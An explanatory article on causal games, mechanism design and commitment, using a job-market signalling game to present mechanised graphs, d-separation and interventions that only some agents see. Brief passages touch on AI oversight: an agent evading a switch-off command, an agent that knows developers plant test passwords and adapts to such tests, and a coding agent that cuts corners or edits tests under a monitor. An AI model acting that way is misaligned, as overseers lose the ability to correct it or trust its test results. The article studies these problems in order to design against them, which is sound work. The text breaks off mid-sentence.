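# Causal mechanism design and commitment as tools for designing safer AI systems

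## What problem do causal mechanism design and commitment address?

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to choose rules under which self-interested people will bring about a desired result. Causal mechanism design applies this idea to causal games, which are graphs showing what each agent in a multi-agent setting observes, decides and values, with arrows that represent causal influence. Commitment is a related tool in which one agent fixes its own policy before the others choose theirs, so that they have to take it into account.

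In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of an objective, whether a person, a firm or a piece of software. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) considers a designer who builds a system for several agents and wants it to serve a wider goal, such as raising total welfare or limiting the harm agents do to one another. The designer can rarely choose the agents' actions, but can change the setting in which they act by altering the rewards for actions, what agents observe, or which options they have.

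The problem is that agents adapt to changes in their situation. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, a group of AI safety researchers, give the example of a contest in which one side gains access to better information. If the adversary knows this, it may behave more cautiously, and the better-informed side can end up worse off than before. Someone who calculated the value of the information while holding the adversary's behaviour fixed would then wrongly conclude that it helped. Similarly, a designer can learn little about a rule's value from its wording, because that value depends on what everybody does once the rule is in place.

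The standard everyday example of a good rule is to let one child cut a cake and the other choose a piece. Eric Maskin, who received the Nobel Memorial Prize in economics in 2007, used it when he described mechanism design to Harvard GSAS, his old graduate school, as "the engineering part of economics". A parent wants two children, Alice and Bob, each to be content with their share, but doesn't know which bits of the cake each child likes best, so it is hard for the parent to cut it fairly. Instead, Bob cuts and Alice chooses. Bob expects Alice to take whichever piece she prefers, so he cuts two pieces that he values equally. Alice then takes the one she likes better. Neither child has tried to be fair, and the parent hasn't needed to know their tastes. In the revised text of his Nobel lecture, Maskin gives a general test, which is that a mechanism succeeds if the outcomes that theory predicts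 for it coincide with the outcomes that the goal identifies as desirable.

A commitment can help the person who makes it by removing one of her options. For example, two friends want to have dinner together, but one prefers Thai food and the other pizza. If the first pays a non-refundable deposit at the Thai restaurant and tells the other, that settles where they eat. This works because her friend knows she has given up the option of pizza.

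A deterrence game in *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova, 2025) illustrates the same effect with numbers. One side threatens to retaliate against an attack and either means it or is bluffing, while its adversary either attacks or holds back. If the threat is real and the adversary attacks, both get −1,000. If the threat is real and the adversary holds back, the threatener gets 1 and the adversary gets −1. If the threat is a bluff, an attack gives the threatener −1 and the adversary 1, while no attack gives both 0. When the two choose at the same moment, a real threat with no attack and a bluff with an attack are both stable, meaning that neither side would gain by changing its choice alone. Once the adversary recognises that the threatener has bound itself to retaliate, it holds back, because attacking would give it −1,000 rather than −1. If the adversary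 can't see the commitment or doesn't believe it, the game is unchanged.

### The job-market game

One small game is enough to introduce most of the theory. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) adapts it from the signalling game that the economist Michael Spence published in 1973.

A worker is hard-working with probability 1/2 and otherwise lazy, and she knows which. She decides whether to go to university, and a firm then decides whether to offer her a job. The firm prefers hard workers, but its automated hiring system has data only on her education. A job adds 5 to her payoff. University subtracts 1 if she is hard-working and 2 if she is lazy. The firm's payoff is 3 for hiring a hard worker, −2 for hiring a lazy one, −1 for rejecting a hard worker (a missed opportunity), and 0 for rejecting a lazy one.

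| Worker | Firm offers the job | Firm rejects her |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-working, university | worker 4, firm 3 | worker −1, firm −1 |
| Hard-working, no university | worker 5, firm 3 | worker 0, firm −1 |
| Lazy, university | worker 3, firm −2 | worker −2, firm 0 |
| Lazy, no university | worker 5, firm −2 | worker 0, firm 0 |

In this model, a university education does not affect the firm's payoffs, so it can matter only as a sign of temperament.

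### Conditional probability, causal graphs and the do-operator

How strongly a degree signals hard work depends on who goes to university. Suppose that 50 out of 100 workers are hard-working, and that half of those go to university while lazy workers never do. Then 25 workers have degrees, all of them hard-working, and 75 have none, of whom 25 are hard-working. The conditional probability of an event is its probability among the cases where some other event holds. So the probability that a worker is hard-working given a degree, written Pr(hard-working | university), is 25/25 = 1, and Pr(hard-working | no university) is 25/75 = 1/3.

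Conditional probabilities describe what an observer may infer, and they can mislead somebody who plans to act. Every graduate in this population is hard-working, yet sending a lazy worker to university won't make her so. To keep the two apart one needs a causal graph, in which each variable is a node and an arrow from one node to another means that the first directly influences the second. The nodes with arrows into a variable are its parents. The job-market game has five variables: temperament (T), education (E), the firm's offer (O), and the utilities of the worker (W) and the firm (F). Temperament has arrows to education and to both utilities. Education has arrows to the offer and to the worker's utility, and the offer has arrows to both utilities. No arrow runs from temperament to the offer, because the firm can't see temperament. Given this graph, the probability of any complete course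 of events is a product with one factor for each variable:

Pr(T, E, O, W, F) = Pr(T) · Pr(E | T) · Pr(O | E) · Pr(W | T, E, O) · Pr(F | T, O)

An intervention sets a variable from outside. Judea Pearl, whose work on causality underlies this approach, writes do(E = university) for sending the worker to university regardless of her temperament. To calculate the resulting probabilities, we remove the factor for education, Pr(E | T), set E to "university" in the other factors, and leave them otherwise unchanged. This removes the arrow from temperament to education in the graph. A graph with probabilities attached is a causal Bayesian network if this method gives the right answer for every variable, or set of variables, that one might fix.

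Now let the firm hire every graduate, and hire applicants without degrees with probability 4/5. If we observe that a worker went to university, we know that she is hard-working, so her expected payoff is 5 − 1 = 4. If somebody sends her there while the firm's hiring policy stays the same, she is lazy half the time, so the average cost of university is 3/2 and her expected payoff is 5 − 3/2 = 7/2. Vonk and colleagues compute a wider gap in a variant of their deterrence game. In one equilibrium, the deterring side sends an explicit warning only when it is strong, and its expected payoff when it sends one is 1. If its allies force it to send the warning regardless of strength, its expected payoff falls to 0, because the adversary still attacks when the deterring side is weak.

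These calculations hold every agent's policy fixed. Whether that is reasonable depends on whether the agents learn of the intervention in time to respond. Ordinary causal models contain no agents, so they cannot represent this distinction.

### What a causal game is

Hammond and colleagues define a causal game as a graph 𝒢 and a set of parameters θ. The graph consists of a list of agents, 1 to n, and a set of variables joined by arrows that never lead in a circle. Each variable is a chance, decision or utility variable. Chance variables, like the worker's temperament, belong to no agent, while every decision or utility variable belongs to one. The parameters θ give the probabilities of each chance and utility variable given its parents.

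The game leaves the probabilities of decisions unspecified, and the agents choose them. A decision rule for a decision D, written π(D | parents of D), gives a probability distribution over actions for each thing the agent might observe at that point. An agent's policy is the set of all its decision rules. In the job-market game each side makes one decision, so the worker's policy consists of two numbers (how likely she is to go to university if hard-working, and if lazy), and so does the firm's (how likely it is to hire with and without a degree). For the game to be causal, the model completed by the agents' policies must be a causal Bayesian network, whichever policies they choose.

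The remaining definitions are those of ordinary game theory. With a full set of policies π in place, every variable has a probability distribution, and agent i's expected utility is the average value of its utility variables, added up:

EUᵢ(π) = Σ over i's utility variables U, and over the values u of each, of u · Pr^π(U = u)

An agent's policy is a best response to the other agents' policies if no alternative would give the agent higher expected utility against them. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each agent, in which every policy is a best response to the rest, so no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. Hammond and colleagues cite a result that at least one such equilibrium exists whenever each agent has "sufficient recall", which roughly means that the best choices for the agent's own decision rules don't depend on each other in a cycle. An agent with a single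 decision automatically meets this condition.

This assumes that the agents know the parameters of the game and that they play best responses. The framework allows the second assumption to be relaxed, for instance by letting each agent choose a policy within some small amount ε of the best, but most of the published results assume exact best responses.

### The equilibria of the job-market game

If the firm believes that an applicant is hard-working with probability m, hiring her yields 3m − 2(1 − m) = 5m − 2 on average, and rejecting her yields −m. Hiring is at least as good when 5m − 2 ≥ −m, or m ≥ 1/3. Since half of all workers are hard-working, a firm that learns nothing from education will hire everyone.

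Hammond and colleagues list three families of equilibria:

1. Nobody studies. The worker never goes to university, and the firm hires applicants without degrees. It may treat graduates in any way at all, since none turn up. The firm's belief about an applicant without a degree is 1/2, above the threshold, so it gets 1/2 on average by hiring against −1/2 by rejecting. The worker gets 5. With a degree she could have at most 4, or 3 if lazy, so she has no reason to change.

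2. Some hard workers study. The lazy worker stays away from university and the hard-working one goes with probability 1/2. The firm hires every graduate, and hires others with probability 4/5. These are the policies used above for the do-operator. A graduate is certainly hard-working, so hiring her gives the firm 3 against −1. An applicant without a degree is hard-working with probability 1/3, exactly the threshold: hiring and rejecting both yield −1/3, and the firm is content to randomise. A hard-working worker gets 5 − 1 = 4 with a degree and 4/5 × 5 = 4 without, so she is content to randomise too. A lazy worker would get 3 with a degree and gets 4 without. The worker's expected utility is 4.

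3. Everybody studies. The worker always goes to university, and the firm hires graduates. If somebody did turn up without a degree, it would hire her with some probability q no greater than 3/5. The firm's belief about a graduate is 1/2, so it hires. The hard-working worker gets 4 and the lazy one 3, while skipping university would bring either of them 5q, which is at most 3. Her expected utility before she learns her temperament is (4 + 3)/2 = 7/2.

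The ceiling of 3/5 comes from the lazy worker, for whom university is dearest. Were q any higher, she would stay at home.

The firm earns the same in every equilibrium, while the worker's payoff falls from 5 to 4 to 7/2. Where everyone or no one has a degree, the firm hires the whole population and earns (3 − 2)/2 = 1/2. Where some hard workers study, a quarter of applicants are graduates who bring it 3 each, and the other three quarters bring it −1/3 on average, so it earns 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2. With these numbers all the studying is waste, and a designer who cared about total welfare would want the equilibrium in which nobody studies.

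The outcome a personnel manager would probably want is not an equilibrium. Suppose the firm hires only graduates, expecting hard workers to get degrees and lazy ones not to. If workers did behave this way, the firm would earn 3/2, three times what it gets in any equilibrium. But lazy workers would behave this way only if they didn't know about the policy. A lazy worker who knows about it gets 0 by staying at home and 3 by going to university, so she goes. Everybody then studies, the degree carries no information, and the firm earns 1/2 again.

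When a game has several equilibria, the question of how well off the worker will be has several answers, here 5, 4 and 7/2, and the definition of equilibrium gives no way to choose between them. Hammond and colleagues therefore ask questions such as whether a change raises an agent's expected payoff in every Nash equilibrium. I think most designers would agree that this is the natural form for safety questions, since a rule that works in one equilibrium but fails in another gives little assurance.

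### Where the formalism comes from

Causal games combine influence diagrams with Pearl's causal models. Decision analysts developed influence diagrams in the 1970s to draw one person's decision problem as a graph of chances, choices and payoffs. Daphne Koller and Brian Milch extended these to several agents in 2003, mainly for computation. Their graphs show which decisions are relevant to which others, and a program can use that to find equilibria faster than it could from a full game tree. The arrows in these graphs need not be causal, though. Pearl's models could handle interventions but had no strategic agents. Hammond and colleagues joined the two approaches in 2023 and added variables for the policies themselves, so that the graph shows how one agent's best policy depends on another's. They covered interventions that all the agents see before choosing a policy and interventions that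 none of them sees. A year later, Mishra and colleagues let each agent see any subset of the interventions. They applied the result to mechanism design and to commitment, which they represent as an intervention on the leader's policy.

This research is young, and its examples are small. Mishra and colleagues call their examples pedagogical and leave larger tests to future work. Vonk and colleagues judge that practical applications of causal game theory remain limited despite theoretical advances.

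The phrase "causal mechanism design" has two uses. Mishra and colleagues use it to mean modifying a causal game so that it meets a specification, a property the designer has set in advance. Everitt and colleagues use it for a theory that they would like to see developed. Their own method uses a graph to determine whether an agent has an incentive to respond to something, such as a command to switch off, but it gives only a yes or a no. It would give a "yes" both for an agent that obeys the command and for one that looks for a way around it. Causal mechanism design, in their sense, would analyze in more detail when an agent responds appropriately and how to give it reason to. Anyone who wanted to build a machine that switches off on request would need something of both, but only Mishra and colleagues' version has theorems and worked examples.

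## How does a causal game show what each agent's policy depends on?

In the job-market game, the worker decides whether to go to university before the firm decides on an offer, so the graph has an arrow from education to the offer and none back. Her choice still depends on the firm's hiring policy. If the firm treated graduates and non-graduates alike, a degree would lower her utility by 1 or 2 without improving her offer. The ordinary graph doesn't show this dependence because it has no node for a policy.

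Hammond and colleagues therefore give every variable in the game a new parent, its mechanism variable, which stands for whatever governs that variable. For a chance or utility variable V it is a parameter variable, Θ_V, whose value is V's table of probabilities. For a decision D it is a decision-rule variable, Π_D, whose value is the rule the agent adopts there. The job-market game gains five nodes in this way:

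- Θ_T, the share of workers who are hard-working
- Θ_W and Θ_F, the payoffs of the worker and the firm
- Π_E, the worker's rule for going to university
- Π_O, the firm's rule for making offers

Each new node so far has a single arrow, to the variable it governs. An ordinary causal model needs no other arrows from these nodes, because it assumes that changing one variable's probabilities leaves the others' unchanged. That assumption fails for agents, who choose their decision rules based on the payoffs and each other's rules. The last step in building the mechanised graph is therefore to draw arrows into each decision-rule variable from the other mechanism variables that the agent must take into account. Parameter variables receive no arrows because their values are the numbers that define the game, which the framework assumes every agent knows.

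*Discovering Agents* (2022) treats a graph of this kind as a physical description of a system and the game graph as a description of the same system in terms of decisions. It gives conditions for translating between them.

### How the agents choose

The arrows in the graph depend on how the agents choose their decision rules. A rationality relation describes this choice by mapping each setting of the mechanism variables that feed into a decision rule to one or more rules the agent might adopt.

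A causal game has to allow for many best responses because agents are often indifferent between policies. In the equilibrium where some hard workers study, a hard-working worker does equally well with or without a degree, so her best responses include always going to university, never going, and going half the time. A function would have to return just one of these policies, and nothing in the game favours one over another.

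Most of the theory uses the best-response relation, which allows an agent only its best responses. When each agent has only one decision, the sets of policies that satisfy this relation for every agent are the Nash equilibria.

Other relations can describe agents with limited ability to calculate. In the equilibrium where nobody studies, hiring is worth 1 more to the firm on average than rejecting, so a firm that rejects applicants with probability r falls short of its best possible average payoff by r. A relation that lets the firm fall short by up to 1/10 therefore allows any r up to 1/10. A relation could also describe agents who act at random or minimise their own utility, though Hammond and colleagues concede that such behaviour would be hard to call rational.

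### Reading independence off a graph

D-separation, a criterion from Pearl's work, lets us find the right arrows without solving the game for every possible set of payoffs, which would be impossible because there are infinitely many. It uses only the graph's arrows to determine whether learning about one variable could give us any information about another, given what we already know.

Any such connection must run along a path, which is a series of arrows that can each be followed in either direction. A path can pass through a variable in three ways.

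- **Chain**, such as T → E → O. In the equilibrium where some hard workers study, the firm hires hard-working applicants with probability 9/10 and lazy ones with probability 4/5. Among applicants without degrees, both figures are 4/5. Knowing the middle variable blocks the path.
- **Fork**, such as W ← T → F. A hard-working applicant finds university cheaper and is worth more to the firm, so temperament links the two payoffs. Knowing her temperament blocks this path too. (The payoffs also have the offer in common, so it takes both T and O to separate them completely.)
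- **Collider**, such as T → F ← O. Here the rule is reversed: the path is blocked until we learn the middle variable, or something that it influences. Among applicants without degrees, temperament and the offer are unrelated. But suppose we hear that the firm's payoff from one of them was negative. If it hired her, she must be lazy, and if it rejected her, she must be hard-working.

A set of known variables d-separates X from Z if it blocks every path between them. X and Z are then independent, given those variables, under every probability distribution that fits the graph. If some path stays open, X and Z are dependent under at least one such distribution.

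### The test for relevance

A mechanism variable is relevant to a decision rule if changing it, while all the others stay the same, can change which rules the rationality relation allows. To see what could make a difference to an agent that plays best responses, write out its expected utility at a decision D. Let x be what the agent observes there, d the action it takes and u the payoff:

EU = Σ over x, d and u of u · Pr(u | d, x) · π(d | x) · Pr(x)

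The agent controls only π(d | x), its decision rule. Everything else in the game can affect the choice of rule only through Pr(u | d, x), which is what the agent can expect from each action given what it has seen, or through Pr(x), which is how often it sees each thing. Hammond and colleagues' test has one condition for each. A mechanism variable M is relevant to the rule for D if and only if at least one of them holds:

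- **Payoff condition:** D and its parents together fail to d-separate M from those of the agent's utilities that lie downstream of D.
- **Observation condition:** with nothing known, M is not d-separated from the parents of D.

The agent must have at least one utility downstream of D, because otherwise it has no reason to prefer one action over another. Both conditions apply to the graph before any arrows are added between mechanism variables.

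In the job-market game there are eight possible arrows to check.

| Mechanism variable | Relevant to the worker's rule, Π_E? | Relevant to the firm's rule, Π_O? |
|---|---|---|
| Share of hard workers, Θ_T | Yes: Θ_T → T | Yes: Θ_T → T → F |
| Worker's payoffs, Θ_W | Yes: Θ_W → W | No |
| Firm's payoffs, Θ_F | No | Yes: Θ_F → F |
| The other side's rule | Yes: Π_O → O → W | Yes: Π_E → E ← T → F |

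The two "no" entries arise because each side's payoff is a collider that the other side never sees. The worker, for example, needs to know how the firm will hire, but once she knows that, knowing why doesn't help her.

The path from the worker's rule to the firm's payoff runs through education, which is a collider here, and is open because the firm observes education. What the firm can infer about temperament from a degree therefore depends on who goes to university.

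The share of hard workers is relevant to the worker's rule only under the observation condition. She knows her own temperament when she decides, so raising the share from 1/2 to 2/3 doesn't change what she can expect or her best responses to a given hiring rule. But if all workers were hard-working, the part of her rule that covers laziness would never be used, and any instruction there would be as good as any other. Once some workers are lazy, a bad instruction there lowers her expected payoff.

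Koller and Milch originally tested only whether one decision rule is relevant to another, of the same agent or a different one, using only the payoff condition. Their test suits agents who choose well even in situations that never arise. Extending it to parameter variables removes the arrow from the share of hard workers to the worker's rule.

### Why the two rules form a cycle

The arrows between Π_E and Π_O run both ways because each side has to consider the other's rule when it picks its own. Although the worker moves first, both sides pick their rules before anyone acts.

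Suppose that lazy workers stay at home, hard workers go to university with probability s, and the firm hires applicants without degrees with probability q. The proportion of hard workers among those applicants is (1 − s)/(2 − s). The firm's hiring threshold is 1/3, so it does best to hire them if s is below 1/2 and reject them if s is above 1/2. A hard worker gets 4 with a degree and expects 5q without one, so she studies if q is below 4/5 and stays at home if q is above 4/5. Each side's best rule therefore depends on the other's, which creates the cycle. Both sides will randomise only if both are indifferent, which requires s = 1/2 and q = 4/5. These are the values in the equilibrium where some hard workers study.

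A cycle can have several solutions, and this game has three families of them. Causal models without agents usually rule out cycles. Mishra and colleagues note that d-separation remains a valid test of independence in graphs with cycles.

### What an arrow establishes, and what a missing one does

The test is sound and complete. Soundness means that a missing arrow rules out dependence under any payoffs and probabilities that fit the graph. In the job-market graph, for example, the worker's best responses cannot vary with the firm's payoffs while the firm's rule stays the same. Soundness is the more useful property for safety work, because a designer seldom knows the exact payoffs but can rule out dependence from the graph alone.

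Completeness means only that, for every arrow, some choice of numbers on the same graph makes the dependence real. Fox (2024) proves this for the observation condition in an Oxford doctoral thesis, *Causality and Strategic Reasoning*, by constructing a game that is contrived but sufficient for the theorem. Each variable on the path to the agent's observation copies the one before it, and the agent's utility equals its action, so action 1 gives utility 1 and action 0 gives utility 0. At first the agent only ever observes a 1, so a rule that responds to a 0 with action 0 is harmless. If the mechanism variable changes so that zeros sometimes appear, that rule lowers the agent's utility and is no longer a best response.

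So an arrow doesn't show how strong a dependence is, or whether it matters for the numbers in a designer's particular game. Suppose the firm gained 1 from hiring a lazy worker instead of losing 2. Hiring would then be better than rejecting for every applicant, so whether a worker studies would no longer affect whether the firm should hire them, but the graph would still contain the arrow from the worker's rule to the firm's.

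A missing arrow rules out only direct dependence. There is no arrow from the firm's payoffs to the worker's rule, yet the change just described would remove the equilibrium in which some hard workers study, because that equilibrium exists only if the firm is indifferent about applicants without degrees. The firm's payoffs affect the worker's rule indirectly, through the arrows from Θ_F to Π_O and from Π_O to Π_E. Showing that something has no bearing on an agent's policy, or changing the graph until it has none, therefore requires checking for chains of arrows as well as single ones.

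All of this assumes that agents play best responses. For agents that choose by some other principle, Hammond and colleagues' method is to list the probabilities the principle uses, then use d-separation to check which mechanism variables could change any of them. Errors in the list or the graph can make the result wrong.

### Comparison with game trees

Economists usually draw a game that unfolds in time as a tree, known as the extensive form, with a branch for every move by an agent or by chance. The job-market tree has seven branching points and eight endings, while the causal game has five variables. The firm's one decision appears in the tree four times, once for each combination of temperament and education, and extra markings show which of these the firm can't tell apart. As Fox points out, one has to compare payoffs at the tree's endings to discover that a degree makes no difference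 to the firm's payoff, whereas the graph shows this by having no arrow from education to that payoff.

A game tree that branches on 20 two-valued variables has more than a million endings, while a graph of the same game has 20 nodes, each with a table whose size depends on the node's number of parents. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) describes influence diagrams with several agents as a compact way to represent games that would be intractable as trees. Hammond and colleagues show how to convert either form into the other and prove that the conversion preserves the Nash equilibria.

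Graphs can also expose more subgames, which are parts of a game that can be solved separately. Subgames help rule out non-credible threats, which are choices an agent would not want to carry out if the situation arose. Hammond and colleagues give an example with two warehouse robots. The first moves quickly or slowly, and the second sees this and decides whether to patrol for breakages, which may obstruct the first. In one Nash equilibrium, the first robot moves quickly and the second patrols whatever the first does. The first robot's expected payoff is then 2, and it would be only 1 if it slowed down. But if it did slow down, the second would get 5 by patrolling and 6 by not patrolling, so its threat to patrol is not credible. A subgame perfect equilibrium excludes such threats by requiring best responses in every subgame.

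In the robot game a tree does this just as well, but it doesn't in a version of the job market game that Hammond and colleagues alter so that the firm's payoff depends on whether a worker has studied and not on whether she is hard-working. If the firm gains 3 from hiring a graduate, 1 from hiring anyone else, and nothing from a rejection, there is a Nash equilibrium in which everybody studies because the firm would reject anyone without a degree. This threat isn't credible, because the firm would rather have 1 than nothing. But the tree has no smaller subgames, since the firm still can't see temperament, so subgame perfection doesn't rule out this equilibrium. The graph no longer has an arrow from temperament to the firm's payoff, so the firm's decision forms a subgame for each level of education. In the solution to these subgames, the firm hires everyone and the worker doesn't study, unless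 the firm can commit to its threat.

Game trees are still more natural when one move ends the game at once and another leads to many more moves, or when the direction of influence between two variables differs from case to case. Economists have also studied trees for much longer, so trees are the better choice for anyone who needs one of the rarer equilibrium refinements.

PyCID is an open-source Python library for causal games. The user lists the arrows, assigns the decisions and utilities to agents, and supplies the available actions and a formula for each payoff. This takes about 30 lines for the job market game. PyCID draws the graph and finds every equilibrium in which no agent randomises. For games with two agents, it can also find equilibria in which agents do randomise, such as the one where some hard workers study. If a game has subgames, PyCID solves them first, which was about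 a thousand times as fast as working from the game tree in a test with nine agents.

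## What happens when only some agents see an intervention?

The arrow from the worker's rule to the firm's rule means that the firm may have reason to respond when workers behave differently, but whether it does depends on whether it finds out. Hammond and colleagues distinguish two extreme cases. In a pre-policy intervention, every agent knows of the change before choosing a policy, so we change the game and then find its equilibria. In a post-policy intervention, no agent knows of the change and they all keep the policies they chose for the original game, so we find that game's equilibria and then make the change.

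The mechanised graph can represent both post-policy and pre-policy interventions. A post-policy intervention acts on an ordinary variable. If we set education to "university", we cut the arrows into education, and the decision rules stay the same because no arrow leads from education to any of them. A pre-policy intervention acts on a mechanism variable. If we set the worker's rule, Π_E, we cut the arrows into it but leave the arrow from Π_E to the firm's rule, Π_O, so the firm adapts. *Discovering Agents* uses the same distinction in explaining how to tell which parts of a system are agents.

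### Sending workers to university without telling the firm

Suppose a government scheme sends every worker to university and the firm doesn't hear of it. The firm can see that each applicant has a degree, but it doesn't know that she had no choice, so it goes on using its old hiring rule. Studying costs a worker 3/2 on average, so if the firm hires graduates with probability q, she expects 5q − 3/2. What q is depends on which equilibrium the two sides were in:

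- If everybody was studying anyway, the firm hires graduates and the worker expects 7/2, as before.
- If some hard workers were studying, the firm also hires every graduate. The worker again expects 7/2, which is 1/2 less than she had.
- If nobody was studying, the firm may have any rule for graduates. The worker used to get 5 and now expects something between −3/2 and 7/2.

Hammond and colleagues list only the end values, −3/2 and 7/2, but q can be anything from 0 to 1, so every value in between is also possible.

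The bad results come from the firm's rule for graduates, which had never mattered until the scheme sent the firm only graduates. Even subgame perfection doesn't exclude a plan to reject them all, because the two rules form a cycle and we can't solve the firm's decision separately. This plan hurts the firm as well as the workers, since rejecting all graduates gives the firm −1/2 on average and hiring them all would give it 1/2. An AI system can be in a similar position when an operator changes its inputs after training. If some kind of input never came up in training, then training didn't reward the system for handling it well.

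### A lottery that the firm knows about

Now suppose that a lottery sends half of all workers to university regardless of temperament and keeps the rest at home, and that the firm knows this before it chooses its rule. A degree then carries no information, so the firm hires everyone. The worker gets 5 for the job and has a one-in-two chance of paying an average of 3/2 for university:

5 − 1/2 × 3/2 = 17/4

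Nobody could have found this number by watching the original game, because workers don't use this rule in any of its equilibria. If the firm hires everyone, no worker wants to pay for a degree. So we can calculate what the worker gets if somebody imposes the rule, but what she gets given that we observe her using it is undefined. If we instead learn that workers always study, only the equilibria where everybody studies remain, and the worker expects 7/2. If we see just one graduate, the equilibria where some hard workers study remain as well, and the answer is 7/2 or 4.

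Hammond and colleagues calculate the results of the forced scheme only when it is hidden, and of the lottery only when it is known. The same arithmetic gives the results for the other two cases, a known forced scheme and a hidden lottery.

| Intervention | Worker's expected utility if the firm doesn't know | If the firm knows |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone goes to university | −3/2 to 7/2 | 7/2 |
| A lottery sends half | 7/4 to 17/4 | 17/4 |

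In both rows, telling the firm gives the worker the best result she could have got under secrecy, because a firm that understands why applicants have degrees has no reason to turn them away.

Hammond and colleagues point out that whether an intervention is "pre-policy" or "post-policy" depends on what agents know when they choose their policies, not on when it happens. A government could introduce the lottery years before the firm designs its hiring system, and the lottery would still be post-policy if the firm had never heard of it. A scheme that starts next year is pre-policy if everyone has already read the announcement. The distinction also matters for safety tests, where a developer might secretly leave a password for an AI agent to find, to see whether the agent uses it. If the agent learned in training that developers run such tests, it chose its policy with them in mind, and a calculation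 that treats the test as a complete surprise will give the wrong answer.

### Four primitive interventions

A designer can do more than force a choice or impose a rule. Mishra and colleagues break interventions down into four basic operations, which they call primitives. They don't illustrate these with AI systems, but a small example with two agents can. A coding agent changes a program, and can work carefully or cut corners. A monitoring agent sees the test results and decides whether to call a human reviewer. Each agent has its own reward.

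- Fix a variable. The operator calls in a reviewer for one particular change, whatever the monitor would have decided. The monitor's decision loses its incoming arrows and takes the value "review".
- Fix a mechanism variable. The operator makes the monitor follow a set rule, such as calling a reviewer for one change in ten at random. Rewriting the table that determines the coding agent's reward is an operation of the same kind.
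- Add a variable. The operator starts a log of the coding agent's commands and lets the monitor read it. The log needs its own table of probabilities, and the monitor now needs a rule that covers whatever the log might contain.
- Remove a variable. The operator takes away the coding agent's choice of whether to edit the tests.

Larger changes combine these. For instance, to let the monitor see how difficult a task was, one can remove the monitor's decision from the graph and add it back with task difficulty as an extra parent.

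Mishra and colleagues' first theorem proves that the four primitives are sound and complete. Soundness means that applying them to a causal game always yields another causal game, so the usual methods still work afterwards. Completeness means that any intervention can be built from a sequence of primitives. A researcher who can calculate the effects of the four primitives can therefore calculate the effects of any intervention.

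The completeness result shows that the primitives can express any change to a game, but not that anyone has the resources or ability to make it. This is because the proof may replace every variable, taking the old game apart and building the new one in its place. In the job-market game, a single primitive sets the share of hard-working people to 1, which no government can do. Fixing the coding agent's decision rule is also a single primitive, but in practice it means making a trained system behave exactly as intended in every situation it may meet, which is most of what AI safety researchers are trying to achieve. To find out what a particular designer can do, one would have to list the operations available to her and the resources each requires, then work out which games she can reach using only those operations.

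Mishra and colleagues also note that the order of operations matters. If the operator wants the coding agent's reward to depend on the new log, she should add the log before she writes the reward table. Otherwise the table has no entries for the log's contents, and she has to rewrite it. If she fixes the same reward table twice, only the later version counts. She can fix the agent's choice about editing tests and then remove it, but only in that order, because a choice that has been removed can't be fixed.

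### Interventions with different audiences

The order that affects results most is whether an intervention comes before or after the agents choose their policies. In Mishra and colleagues' framework, each intervention can be visible to any subset of the agents.

In the job-market game, the worker's expected utility after an intervention depends on who knows about it and on which equilibrium the players started from. Suppose a rival employer recruits many of the hard workers, so that their share among applicants falls from 1/2 to 1/4. In the mechanised graph, this fixes the mechanism variable Θ_T. Each side may or may not know about the change. A side that knows responds to it, while a side that doesn't know keeps the rule it had in the old equilibrium.

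| Who knows of the fall | Nobody was studying | Some hard workers were studying | Everybody was studying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 5 | 4 | 13/4 |
| Only the worker | 5 | 4 | 13/4 |
| Only the firm | 0 | 1/2 | −7/4 |

The top two rows are the same because the fall doesn't change the worker's best responses to a given hiring rule, and a firm that doesn't know about the fall keeps its rule.

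The bottom row is much worse for her. When nobody studies, the firm now believes an applicant is a hard worker with probability 1/4, below its hiring threshold of 1/3, so it rejects everybody. When everybody studies, it still rejects everybody, but the workers have paid for their degrees, so the worker expects 1/4 × (−1) + 3/4 × (−2) = −7/4. When half of the hard workers study, those who do make up an eighth of all applicants. The firm hires only them, and the worker expects 1/8 × 4 = 1/2.

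If both sides know about the intervention, none of the old equilibria survives, and there are two kinds of new ones. In the first kind, nobody studies, the firm rejects all applicants without degrees, and the worker gets 0. The firm must also hire graduates with probability at most 1/5, or hard workers would start to study. In the second kind, all hard workers and two-thirds of lazy ones study, and the firm hires graduates with probability 2/5 and rejects everyone else. A third of graduates are then hard-working, which leaves the firm indifferent about hiring them. A hard worker gets 2 − 1 = 1 and a lazy one gets 0 whether she studies or not, so the worker's expected payoff is 1/4.

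Knowing about the fall can protect the worker from paying for a useless degree, but it doesn't always help her. If some hard workers were studying beforehand, she gets 1/2 if she doesn't know and at most 1/4 if she does. The firm also does better in that case if she doesn't know, earning 1/4 rather than the −1/4 it gets in either of the new equilibria. This is because lazy workers who don't know about the fall don't go to university in large numbers, which would make a degree a worse signal.

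### Putting the interventions in sequence

Mishra and colleagues' second theorem represents who sees which interventions by the order in which interventions and policy choices occur. It sorts the interventions into blocks, P₁, P₂ and so on, and the agents choose their policies between the blocks. Each agent responds to the game as changed by the earlier blocks and doesn't anticipate the later ones. An intervention that everybody sees goes before all the choices, and one that nobody sees goes after them all. An intervention that only the firm sees goes after the worker's choice and before the firm's.

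This order depends on which agents know about the intervention, not on who moves first in the game. The worker goes to university before the firm makes an offer, but if she knew about the fall and the firm didn't, the firm would come first in the order. The same method covers a hidden change to payoffs, or a commitment that only some of the agents have seen.

It is less obvious what to do when each side has seen something that the other hasn't. Suppose only the worker knows of a new grant for students, and only the firm knows that the share of hard workers has fallen. If each block only added a change, whoever chose later would see both. But the primitives can turn any game into any other, so a block can also undo an earlier change. The first block introduces the grant, and the worker chooses. The second withdraws the grant and lowers the share, and the firm chooses. The last restores the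 grant, and we calculate the results.

However, the firm is then responding to a worker whose rule already reflects a grant the firm has never heard of. This is reasonable if the firm has seen how workers behave, for example in its records of past applicants. If it has to guess, the result depends on what it believes the worker has seen, and perhaps on what it thinks she believes about the firm. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (2025) is about beliefs of this kind. MAIDs are multi-agent influence diagrams, from which causal games developed.

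### Running the algorithm on two agents

Mishra and colleagues' Algorithm 1 turns this sequence into a calculation. Take the case where only the firm knows that the share of hard workers has fallen, and let the question be what the worker can expect. With the blocks in the order that the theorem requires, the steps are:

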